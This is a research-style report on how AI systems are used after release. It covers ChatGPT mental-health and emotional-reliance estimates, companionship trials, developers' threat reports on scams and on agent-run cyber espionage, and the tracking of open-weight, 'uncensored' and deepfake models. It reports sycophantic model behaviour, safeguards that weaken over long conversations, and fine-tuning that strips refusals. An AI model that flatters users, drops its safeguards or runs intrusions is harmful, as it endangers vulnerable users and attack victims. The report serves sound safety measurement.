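| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The estimates are also very sensitive to detection errors. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, the measured share would be 0.01% even if no user had psychosis or mania. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

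These figures measure shares of use, not how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI tested its models on difficult conversations, but it chose ones that were likely to cause errors and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Outsiders therefore have an estimate of w for suicidal conversations but no usable estimate of r, and can't work out how many people received a harmful answer.

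Long conversations make the risk of harm harder to measure. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken over many messages, and someone who treats a chatbot as a companion may well talk to it for hours. A long conversation is riskier even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. A test that grades one answer to one question measures only the chance of harm from a single early reply, when the safeguards work best.

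By October, OpenAI had built a set of long conversations that were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. The announcement does not specify whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, nearly two thirds of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply.

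### What the trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes.

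People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use might have harmed them, or people who were already struggling might have used it more. The trial cannot show which, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the minimum. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether they would have been better off without it.

Zhao and colleagues blocked more than thirty AI assistants for their 625 participants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. This group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

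These effects are small, and expectations could explain part of them, since participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Still, 84% of participants mainly used ChatGPT for productivity, and some participants said that during the trial they had asked friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. So a developer that looked for an effect on loneliness only in companionship conversations might miss much of it.

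The model's manner matters too. Kirk and colleagues adjusted an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. Participants talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the month, the warm versions raised people's sadness at ending a conversation by 6 points and their intention to seek AI companionship by nearly 6. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

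A separate group in the same study had only one conversation, and the model's warmth had no significant effect on their intention to seek AI companionship a month later. This is a problem for pre-release testing, because a warm model looks most appealing in a single session, which cannot show the attachment that may follow. The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update was similarly biased towards first impressions.

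Trying emotional support from AI can also increase demand for it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who talked to the chatbot would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to a person. The comparison with strangers probably favours the chatbot, since most people would rather confide in a friend. But the researchers also analysed the 28-day trial with OpenAI and found that daily conversations about personal topics shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI. If this holds outside trials, personal conversations could become more common without any change in the model or in who uses it.

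### The case for companionship

Many people turn to a chatbot because nobody else is available. In the online discussions that *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined, users often said they did this when they felt isolated or when the support they had seemed insufficient. For someone grieving at three in the morning, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation at all.

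Shi and colleagues found that people who had chosen to talk to AI rated the conversation higher for empathy and satisfaction than people who had talked to a human. They also cite a meta-analysis in which short empathic replies from AI scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those from humans. People who had wanted a human but got the chatbot saw much less advantage in it, although an automated grader rated its replies equally empathetic. Part of the benefit seems to come from preferring AI.

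Evidence of lasting benefit is stronger for chatbots with a specific therapeutic purpose. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, a 2026 trial, reports a sustained reduction in distress after one session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. The control group only filled in questionnaires, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot was better than another activity, such as writing in a diary. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds stronger evidence for structured therapy chatbots than for companions. It also finds that researchers have documented dependence in some subgroups but have not yet established how much dependence chatbots cause across the population.

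There is very little evidence on whether AI companionship helps older people. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants in total and found no significant reduction in loneliness, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a very large benefit or a very large harm.

Fears of addiction may also be exaggerated for some users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games each day. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

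### What OpenAI changed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with personality or honesty, even when A/B tests looked good. Nearly six months later, in October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT also began to route sensitive conversations to safer models and to suggest breaks during long sessions.

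GPT-5 came out before these additions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that at launch the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. OpenAI later tested an earlier version of GPT-5 and the version updated in October on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. An automated grader rated 27% of the earlier version's responses acceptable and 92% of the October version's. For emotional reliance, the share of acceptable responses rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory responses in real traffic by 65% for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

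Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, depending on the topic. This is better evidence than the automated scores, because OpenAI used the same written guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance. A model could learn to satisfy those guidelines without becoming equally good at what they leave out. However, the clinicians worked with OpenAI and agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

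ChatGPT's answers probably improved, but these results don't show whether its users became less lonely or less dependent on it. To find out, OpenAI would have to follow, for several weeks, users of the old and new versions, because Kirk and colleagues found effects after a month that did not appear after a single conversation.

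## How does malicious use change over time?

Criminals, propagandists and spies also find new uses for AI systems after release. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from threat intelligence reports, in which developers describe malicious users they have found and banned. OpenAI began its series in February 2024, and Anthropic and Google publish their own. Since then, AI has taken on a growing part of the operations they describe, from writing a scammer's messages to carrying out most of a computer break-in. But the reports cover only users the developers caught, so they are much better evidence of what some malicious users do than of how many people do it.

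### From writing messages to running operations

At first, malicious users mostly wanted the same help as office workers. Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that until January 2025 they had used Google's Gemini mostly to get more done. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case from this time, a "pig butchering" scam, in which fraudsters win someone's trust and then take their money. The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less foreign.

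Later reports describe established criminal businesses that use AI throughout their operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the groups OpenAI banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. In February 2026, OpenAI described one such business, which it named Date Bait. The scam very likely ran from Cambodia and offered Indonesian men a fake dating service. It used a chatbot as a receptionist, and human staff then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed victims for larger and larger payments. The scammers also used ChatGPT to analyse their accounts, get tax advice, track the performance of departments such as "Lead Generation" and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers.

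Some groups use several AI models. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics, involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers. A safety test would rightly count the refusal as a success, even though the refusal apparently did not stop the campaign.

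The biggest change came when attackers began using agents. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and labels GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking into computer networks, from scouting targets to preparing stolen data. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

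Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material. One Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The human operator stepped in mostly to revise the agents' saved instructions. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used agents to do nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company.

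Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a similar case that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker used AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in less than six hours.

The older roles continue alongside the new ones. OpenAI described Date Bait three months after Anthropic announced GTG-1002. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported a "new operational phase" in which attackers used AI for more than productivity. But the February 2026 edition was again largely about productivity, in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malicious software.

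### Old crimes and new strata

Most of the schemes are old. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence of new tactics in its cyber cases, or that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. A year later, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and on a larger scale. His team also reported that attackers were automating much more of their work.

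Influence operations have changed even less. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Dark Clark, a Russian operation that tried to damage Ukraine's image in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* explains that the operation set up a fake research centre and hired local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports apparently without knowing whom they worked for. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, OpenAI judged that AI made the content quicker to produce and more fluent, but that the methods largely resembled those used before generative AI.

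Producing more text does not guarantee a larger audience. In one operation, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate campaign built around a supposed expert community in Israel, which still seems to have reached relatively few people.

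Some malicious uses are exceptions to this continuity. Google's November 2025 report described malicious software that uses AI to change its own behaviour while it runs. In May 2026, Google announced that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with help from AI. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

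An old crime can still be a new kind of AI use. Extortion is the same crime whether a person or an AI agent breaks into the network, but the product, the tools and the amount of human supervision differ. A test of whether a model refuses to write a fraudulent email cannot show whether it would help with a break-in that takes many steps. The people involved may also be different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. By September 2026, Anthropic no longer considered the sophistication of an attack a reliable sign of who was behind it.

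The failure rate in these strata is hard to define because many of the requests look harmless. OpenAI puts tasks such as translating text, modifying code and creating a website in a "gray zone" because they could serve either a legitimate business or a scam. Even a good translation is arguably a failure if a scammer sends it to a victim. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each exchange alone.

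### Why the reports do not give a rate

Suppose a developer has N users, and a share w of them use its system for some kind of crime. Investigators catch a fraction d of these users, and the developer publishes a fraction p of the cases they catch. If each case involves one user, the expected number of published cases is

C = N · w · d · p

The reports give C, but an assessor needs w to know the usage mix. The other three terms can all change while w stays the same.

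The number of weekly ChatGPT users grew by 60% between April and October 2025. That growth alone would have raised the number of cases by 60%.

Investigators also get better at catching people. *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes OpenAI describing AI as a "force multiplier" for its investigators. If a better detector raised the fraction of scammers caught from 5% to 15%, bans would triple even if the number of scammers stayed the same. When nobody looks for a kind of abuse, the fraction caught is close to zero, so a new detector can make an existing kind of abuse look new. The announcement of Anthropic's August 2025 report highlighted extortion, job fraud and ransomware, while its September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons. The difference could mean that people had started to attempt new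 kinds of harm, or that Anthropic had started to look for them or write about them.

Anthropic says the cases it reports "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. If a developer always picks the most novel cases, abuse will seem to become more and more novel even if ordinary abuse hardly changes.

Abuse can look less serious than it is because careful groups are harder to catch than careless ones, such as a scammer who tells ChatGPT his occupation. One scam network seems to have removed the long dashes from its messages because people had come to see them as a sign of AI writing. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks, and the developer's records would have shown the requests as the key owner's. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against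 it. The safeguards may well have worked, but Anthropic would also have found none if the abusers had escaped notice.

Each developer also sees only its own platform. Adding their reports together would count some groups twice. For example, Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025 that OpenAI linked to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. The total would also miss other abuse, especially by people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

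The closest thing to a proper count is Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that the most common use was making malicious software and other tools for attacks, which 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) did. This is a share of banned accounts, not of all users or all attackers. Anthropic has also used the results to update its detectors, so the next set of bans may differ even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

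OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit them. This is OpenAI's most reassuring figure, but it has a similar weakness. If OpenAI's investigators missed half of the attempts to commit scams, the true ratio would be at most 1.5 to 1.

### What would make the reports comparable

The published figures for reach and effect do not fit into one series, because they count different things.

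| Operation | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations | Targets, whether or not the attackers got in |
| Date Bait | Hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day | Claims in the scammers' own messages, which OpenAI could not verify |
| Credential theft investigated by Mandiant | Thousands of credentials in under six hours | Stolen login details, not losses from their use |
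| GTG-20006 | More than 20 organisations | Targets of planning, scouting or attacks |
| Bogus Bylines, an Iranian influence operation | Nearly 100 articles | Articles that outlets published or syndicated, not readers |

OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations on a common scale, the Brookings Breakout Scale, which researchers developed for this purpose. Dark Clark scored five, the second-highest level, because there was evidence that it had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The articles from Bogus Bylines scored four, and its social media comments, which received little engagement, scored two. Readers can use these scores to compare the operations that OpenAI found, but not to estimate how many it missed.

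To show a trend, a developer would need to publish the number of accounts it bans in each category, including categories with no interesting cases. In October 2026, OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the two influence operations it reported. The categories would also have to stay the same from one report to the next, with a separate group for anything that does not fit. That group matters because OpenAI found some purposes it had not anticipated when it compared feared and actual misuse in 2022.

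The choice of dates also affects how malicious use appears to change over time. Bogus Bylines placed articles between July 2025 and October 2026. A chart based on the publication dates of reports would put the whole operation in October 2026, fifteen months after it began.

The lack of dates also makes it hard to interpret Google's latest findings. In early September 2026, Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. Ten weeks later, it described a system that found and exploited weaknesses without human involvement, and linked it to activity against French websites. Attackers may have started using such systems between the two reports, or Google may have discovered use that began earlier. Knowing when the activity started and when Google detected it would help to settle this, as would a fixed definition of "fully autonomous".

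Readers need to know how much traffic the developer reviewed and how it chose what to review. Developers need detectors that search for suspicious accounts, because the simplest design, checking a random sample of accounts every quarter with the same procedure, can miss rare attackers. If one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker, a random sample of 10,000 would contain no attackers about nine times out of ten. When developers introduce a new detector, they could keep the old one running on the same traffic for a while and publish both counts, which would show how much of an increase came from the change.

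### Do the reports overstate the threat?

After Anthropic's September 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically. Outside evidence exists for some operations. The FBI has warned the public about a scam described in OpenAI's February 2026 report, in which fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. Two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft published its own account of a method that GTG-20006 used.

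The complaint is stronger when it comes to how much the AI contributed. In one of OpenAI's cases, the banned accounts overlapped with an espionage campaign that the security company Trellix had already described, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the campaign's malware. The overlap confirms that the campaign existed, but not that ChatGPT made much difference to it.

Even if an assessor had full access to the records, the share of work attributed to AI would depend on how they divided up the work. If a person chooses a target and an agent then takes 99 actions, the operation is 99% automated when every step counts equally, even though the person made the most important decision. The 80–90% figure for GTG-1002 is therefore weak evidence of how much harder the campaign would have been without Claude.

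Anthropic tries to assess this difference directly by considering how AI affects an attack's speed, scale and depth. It argues that campaigns like the ones it found would have required many skilled operators even a year earlier. This is plausible, especially for the cases involving lone individuals, but it is an expert judgement, because nobody observed the same attackers working without AI.

Developers can also benefit commercially from alarming findings. On the day Google released its November 2026 report, the company's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted a product that uses Gemini to defend against autonomous attacks. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist makes the claim in the title and adds that AI has helped attackers' operations. Surveying attackers is hardly possible, but a claim he presents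 as an assumption should carry less weight than a documented case.

The developers' reports answer part of the criticism. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use, and hopes its findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns. OpenAI is right to treat attackers' claims of success with caution, because the people behind Dark Clark asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. These caveats make the individual cases more credible. But an independent investigator would need the conversation records to check how much the AI contributed. Developers could share these in confidence, without publishing anything useful to attackers.

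## What can be known about the uses of open-weight models?

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Developers' threat reports leave out people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Outsiders can follow some of what happens to the files, but very little of what people do with them.

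### After publication

People can modify and use an open-weight model without its developer ever hearing from them. Suppose a developer publishes a model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. A hobbyist downloads it and makes a fine-tune by training it further on fantasy stories. Someone else merges the fine-tune with a second model by combining their parameters. A third person compresses the merged model to fit on a laptop and uploads it under a new name. A fourth installs that copy through Ollama, a free program for running models.

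The developer of an open-weight model can see how often people download the original from Hugging Face, but downloads of a copy count towards the account that uploaded it. If the uploader does not name the parent model, the developer may never find the copy. When somebody runs the model on a private machine, the questions and answers stay there. Each company that hosts open-weight models and sells access to them could study its own customers' traffic, but the model's developer usually can't.

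A developer that releases a model's weights loses control over the model as well as information about its use. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update from ChatGPT, but it could not have withdrawn copies on other people's computers.

### Downloads and family trees

Downloads are the most complete public record. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) compiled Hugging Face's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted no more than one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Downloads still overstated the popularity of old models, because some software fetches them automatically without really using them, so for many results they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

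Three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads in the latest year. A developer that checked only its own account would miss all of these downloads. Among the most popular models, those that generate text received only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. The rest included models that make images, process speech or sort documents, so total downloads are a poor guide to chatbot use.

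Even a perfect count of downloads would be a poor measure of use, because a company that downloads a model once might serve a million customers with it or never use it at all. Longpre and colleagues call downloads a proxy at best, though they consider them the most reliable one available.

A fine-tune's description can give some idea of its purpose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking fine-tunes to the models they came from. Descriptions get shorter down the family tree and rely more on templates and automatically generated text, so an assessor can often trace a model's origins without learning its purpose. Licences also tend to become more permissive, so someone who downloads a distant descendant may never see the original developer's restrictions.

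### Traffic through a router

*State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, both open-weight and closed. This dataset is the nearest equivalent to the usage shares that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, because it records requests instead of files. *2025 AI Ecosystem*, a blog summary of the study, reports that open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. More than half of the open-weight tokens were for creative role-play, and programming came second.

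OpenRouter's figures do not establish that role-play is the main use of open-weight models everywhere. Longpre and colleagues decided against using them because OpenRouter's users and selection of models are limited, and because the figures over-represent models that people cannot easily get through another service. The figures would not include a bank that runs Llama on its own servers. Counting tokens also gives more weight to long conversations. If role-play sessions used ten times as many tokens as other sessions, they could account for half of all tokens but only 9% of sessions.

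### Scans for exposed servers

Some people who run a model on their own server leave it open to the whole internet, perhaps often by accident. *Silent Brothers* describes how security researchers at SentinelLABS searched for such Ollama servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Arghire (2026) reports in *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* that they made 7.23 million observations over 293 days and found 175,000 servers in 130 countries. About 23,000 of the servers accounted for most of the activity.

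SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that a scan found tool calling, which lets a model run code or retrieve live data, on 48% of exposed servers. Many machines that no developer monitors can therefore support agentic use. The scan does not show how many people use tool calling, or for what.

A separate scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 exposed servers and sent each two harmless questions. About 1,500 answered at least one. More than a quarter of the servers were not on Ollama's default port, the numbered channel that a simpler scan would check. The difference between 10,600 and 175,000 is not evidence of growth, because the larger total was built up over 293 days and can include servers that were exposed only briefly.

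Both scans miss every secured server, as well as laptops that accept no outside connections. The servers they find belong disproportionately to careless owners, who may use models differently from careful ones.

### Models without their safety training

Other researchers look for models that someone has modified to stop them refusing requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 17,727 candidates published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and used GPT-5 to sort them. Of these, 12,360 were relevant, including 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), collected 17,104 models in a similar search. The reported number of "uncensored" models could therefore be about 3,500, about 12,000 or more than 17,000, depending on whether it counts originals, relevant files or all search results.

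The copies make these models hard to remove. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually in other people's accounts. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, so deleting that producer's account would leave most of the files in place. But three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of them, which had uploaded 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but people who downloaded its files can still use them.

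Production of original models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after the release of a tool that reduced the work to a single command. Growth in applications built on these models had already accelerated months earlier on GitHub, a site for sharing software, as Ollama made the models easier to install. New applications increased from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. 10a Labs concludes that applications depend more on easy access than on the supply of models. The timing fits this, since growth in applications accelerated before model production jumped, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as better models.

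The applications give some idea of purpose. Of the 1,643 the researchers found, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. The researchers classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The share of users who are malicious may differ, because many of the projects may have hardly any users (they average about seven "stars", or public bookmarks, each) and criminals have good reason not to publish their code.

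Keyword searches also miss models that lost some of their safety behaviour by accident. They find models whose makers advertise the missing safeguards, but the name of a fine-tune for customer service would not show such a loss.

### Image models made to depict real people

The purpose of an image model is sometimes obvious from its file. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins (2025) identified almost 35,000 model variants made to produce pictures of particular people without their consent. They were hosted on Hugging Face and Civitai, mostly on Civitai, and had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

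The study is unusually good evidence of harmful use, because a model variant trained to depict one private individual has few other uses. But it doesn't count images or victims. The average variant had about 430 downloads, each downloader could have made a thousand pictures or none, and several variants may depict the same person. Many, but not all, of the descriptions signalled an intention to make intimate images. The study also covers only variants that people chose to share. Someone who wants to harass a former partner can make one in as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer, without uploading it.

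### Testing what others might do to a model

Further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even if nobody intends it to. Refusals depend on some of the same parameters that fine-tuning adjusts, so training on a company's customer emails could weaken refusals even if none of the emails mentions anything dangerous. Deliberate training can remove refusals almost completely. Before gpt-oss was released, OpenAI researchers trained it to comply with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its refusal rate fell to near 0%, while its general abilities stayed about the same. This shows what a determined person can achieve, but not how much safety a typical well-meant fine-tune loses.

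A test of the original model can therefore greatly understate what a modified version can do. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored higher than the human experts.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of the modifications that malicious people could make. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then modified the larger gpt-oss model as such an attacker might, in two areas.

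For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it to answer specialist questions and spot errors in laboratory procedures. The trained model did slightly better than o3, a model OpenAI offers only through its own services, on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, which made little difference. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

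OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High either. The researchers also found that other open-weight models already matched or came close to the released gpt-oss on most of the biology benchmarks. They had not fine-tuned those models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

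The study may still have underestimated what an attacker could do. Its training sets were fairly small and its tools simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Pre-release tests can also cover only the modifications known at the time, while anyone who kept the 2025 weights can apply better training methods as they are developed.

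Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each model with its rivals also has a weakness. Each release in a series could add very little capability, but together they could reach a dangerous level. If every release were 3% more capable than the best existing model, ten releases would raise capability by about 34%.

The study leaves out most of the uses in this section, including role-play and sexual images of real people. In the formula for the overall failure rate, it estimates a bad-case value of r for two strata, but it cannot estimate w, the share of people who will use the model in those ways.

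### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

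The European Commission uses the amount of computation in the additional training as an indication of a significant change. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Additional training that indicates a new provider |
|---|---|
| Its training computation, or enough to estimate it | More than a third of that amount |
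| Not its computation, but it is a model with systemic risk | More than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Not its computation, and it has no systemic risk | More than a third of 10²³ FLOP |

If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, for example, a modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴. The new provider's documentation need only cover the modification, including any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for these models, including assessing and reducing the risks. According to the guidelines, this is because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk.

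The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently be large enough. The deepfake variants fall far short. In 15 minutes, a consumer graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second would do about 10¹⁷ operations, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than even the lowest figure in the table. Removing a model's refusals can also take very little computation compared with training it, yet might well increase systemic risk, so the broad definition could cover some cases that the indicator misses. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it specifies as the cases above one third.

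The high threshold spares hobbyists and small companies paperwork that most of their fine-tunes would hardly justify. But it also means that a fine-tune can spread widely without anyone having a provider's duty to document what changed. Modifiers may have other legal duties, for instance if they build the model into a product. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

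### What openness offers in return

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's reasons are that open models can support research and economic growth, and that publishing a model's weights and information about it already makes the model more transparent.

Open weights make some kinds of research possible. Kirk and colleagues could make Llama warmer or colder for their trial of companionship because they had access to its parameters. An outside researcher who doubts a developer's safety figures can run the same model on the same questions, even after the developer has moved on to a newer version. The developer of a closed service may change or withdraw the model before anyone has repeated the test.

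Open weights make it easier for outsiders to measure how often a model fails at a given task, but harder for anyone to measure how much of the model's use that task accounts for. If researchers suspect that people use a model for advice about medicines, they can test how often it gives dangerous answers, but they can't find out how many people ask.

Some of this loss of visibility also benefits users. A person who asks about an illness or an abusive partner may prefer a model on their own computer because no company keeps a record of the conversation. A law that required every private copy to report its use would take away this privacy, and people who wanted to hide their use could probably remove the reporting.

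How much open weights help outside scrutiny depends on what else developers publish. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Without the data, a researcher can show that a model gives bad advice about medicines but will find it much harder to learn why.

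## Can the uses of a general-purpose AI system be anticipated before release?

Before release, a developer has no record of how people use a system and has to predict it. The prediction can go wrong because nobody thinks of a particular use, which leaves its stratum untested. The developer might also think of a use but misjudge its share of total use, w, or how often it goes wrong, r, and how serious the results are. Forecasters have often named the uses that later mattered, but they have been much less successful at predicting how common those uses would become and what harm they would do.

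### What OpenAI expected of GPT-3

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had designed its rules and detection systems mainly for abuses that research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, then a model for writing code. But people also used the models to advertise dubious medical products and role-play racist fantasies.

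The retrospective states that these two abuses featured less prominently than influence operations in OpenAI's first risk assessments, but not whether anyone there had thought of them beforehand. Neither is hard to imagine, since spammers had been advertising dubious pills by email for years. OpenAI probably misjudged how common they would be. *Generative AI Misuse*, a 2024 study of real cases, lists profit, fraud and harassment alongside opinion manipulation among the goals of misuse.

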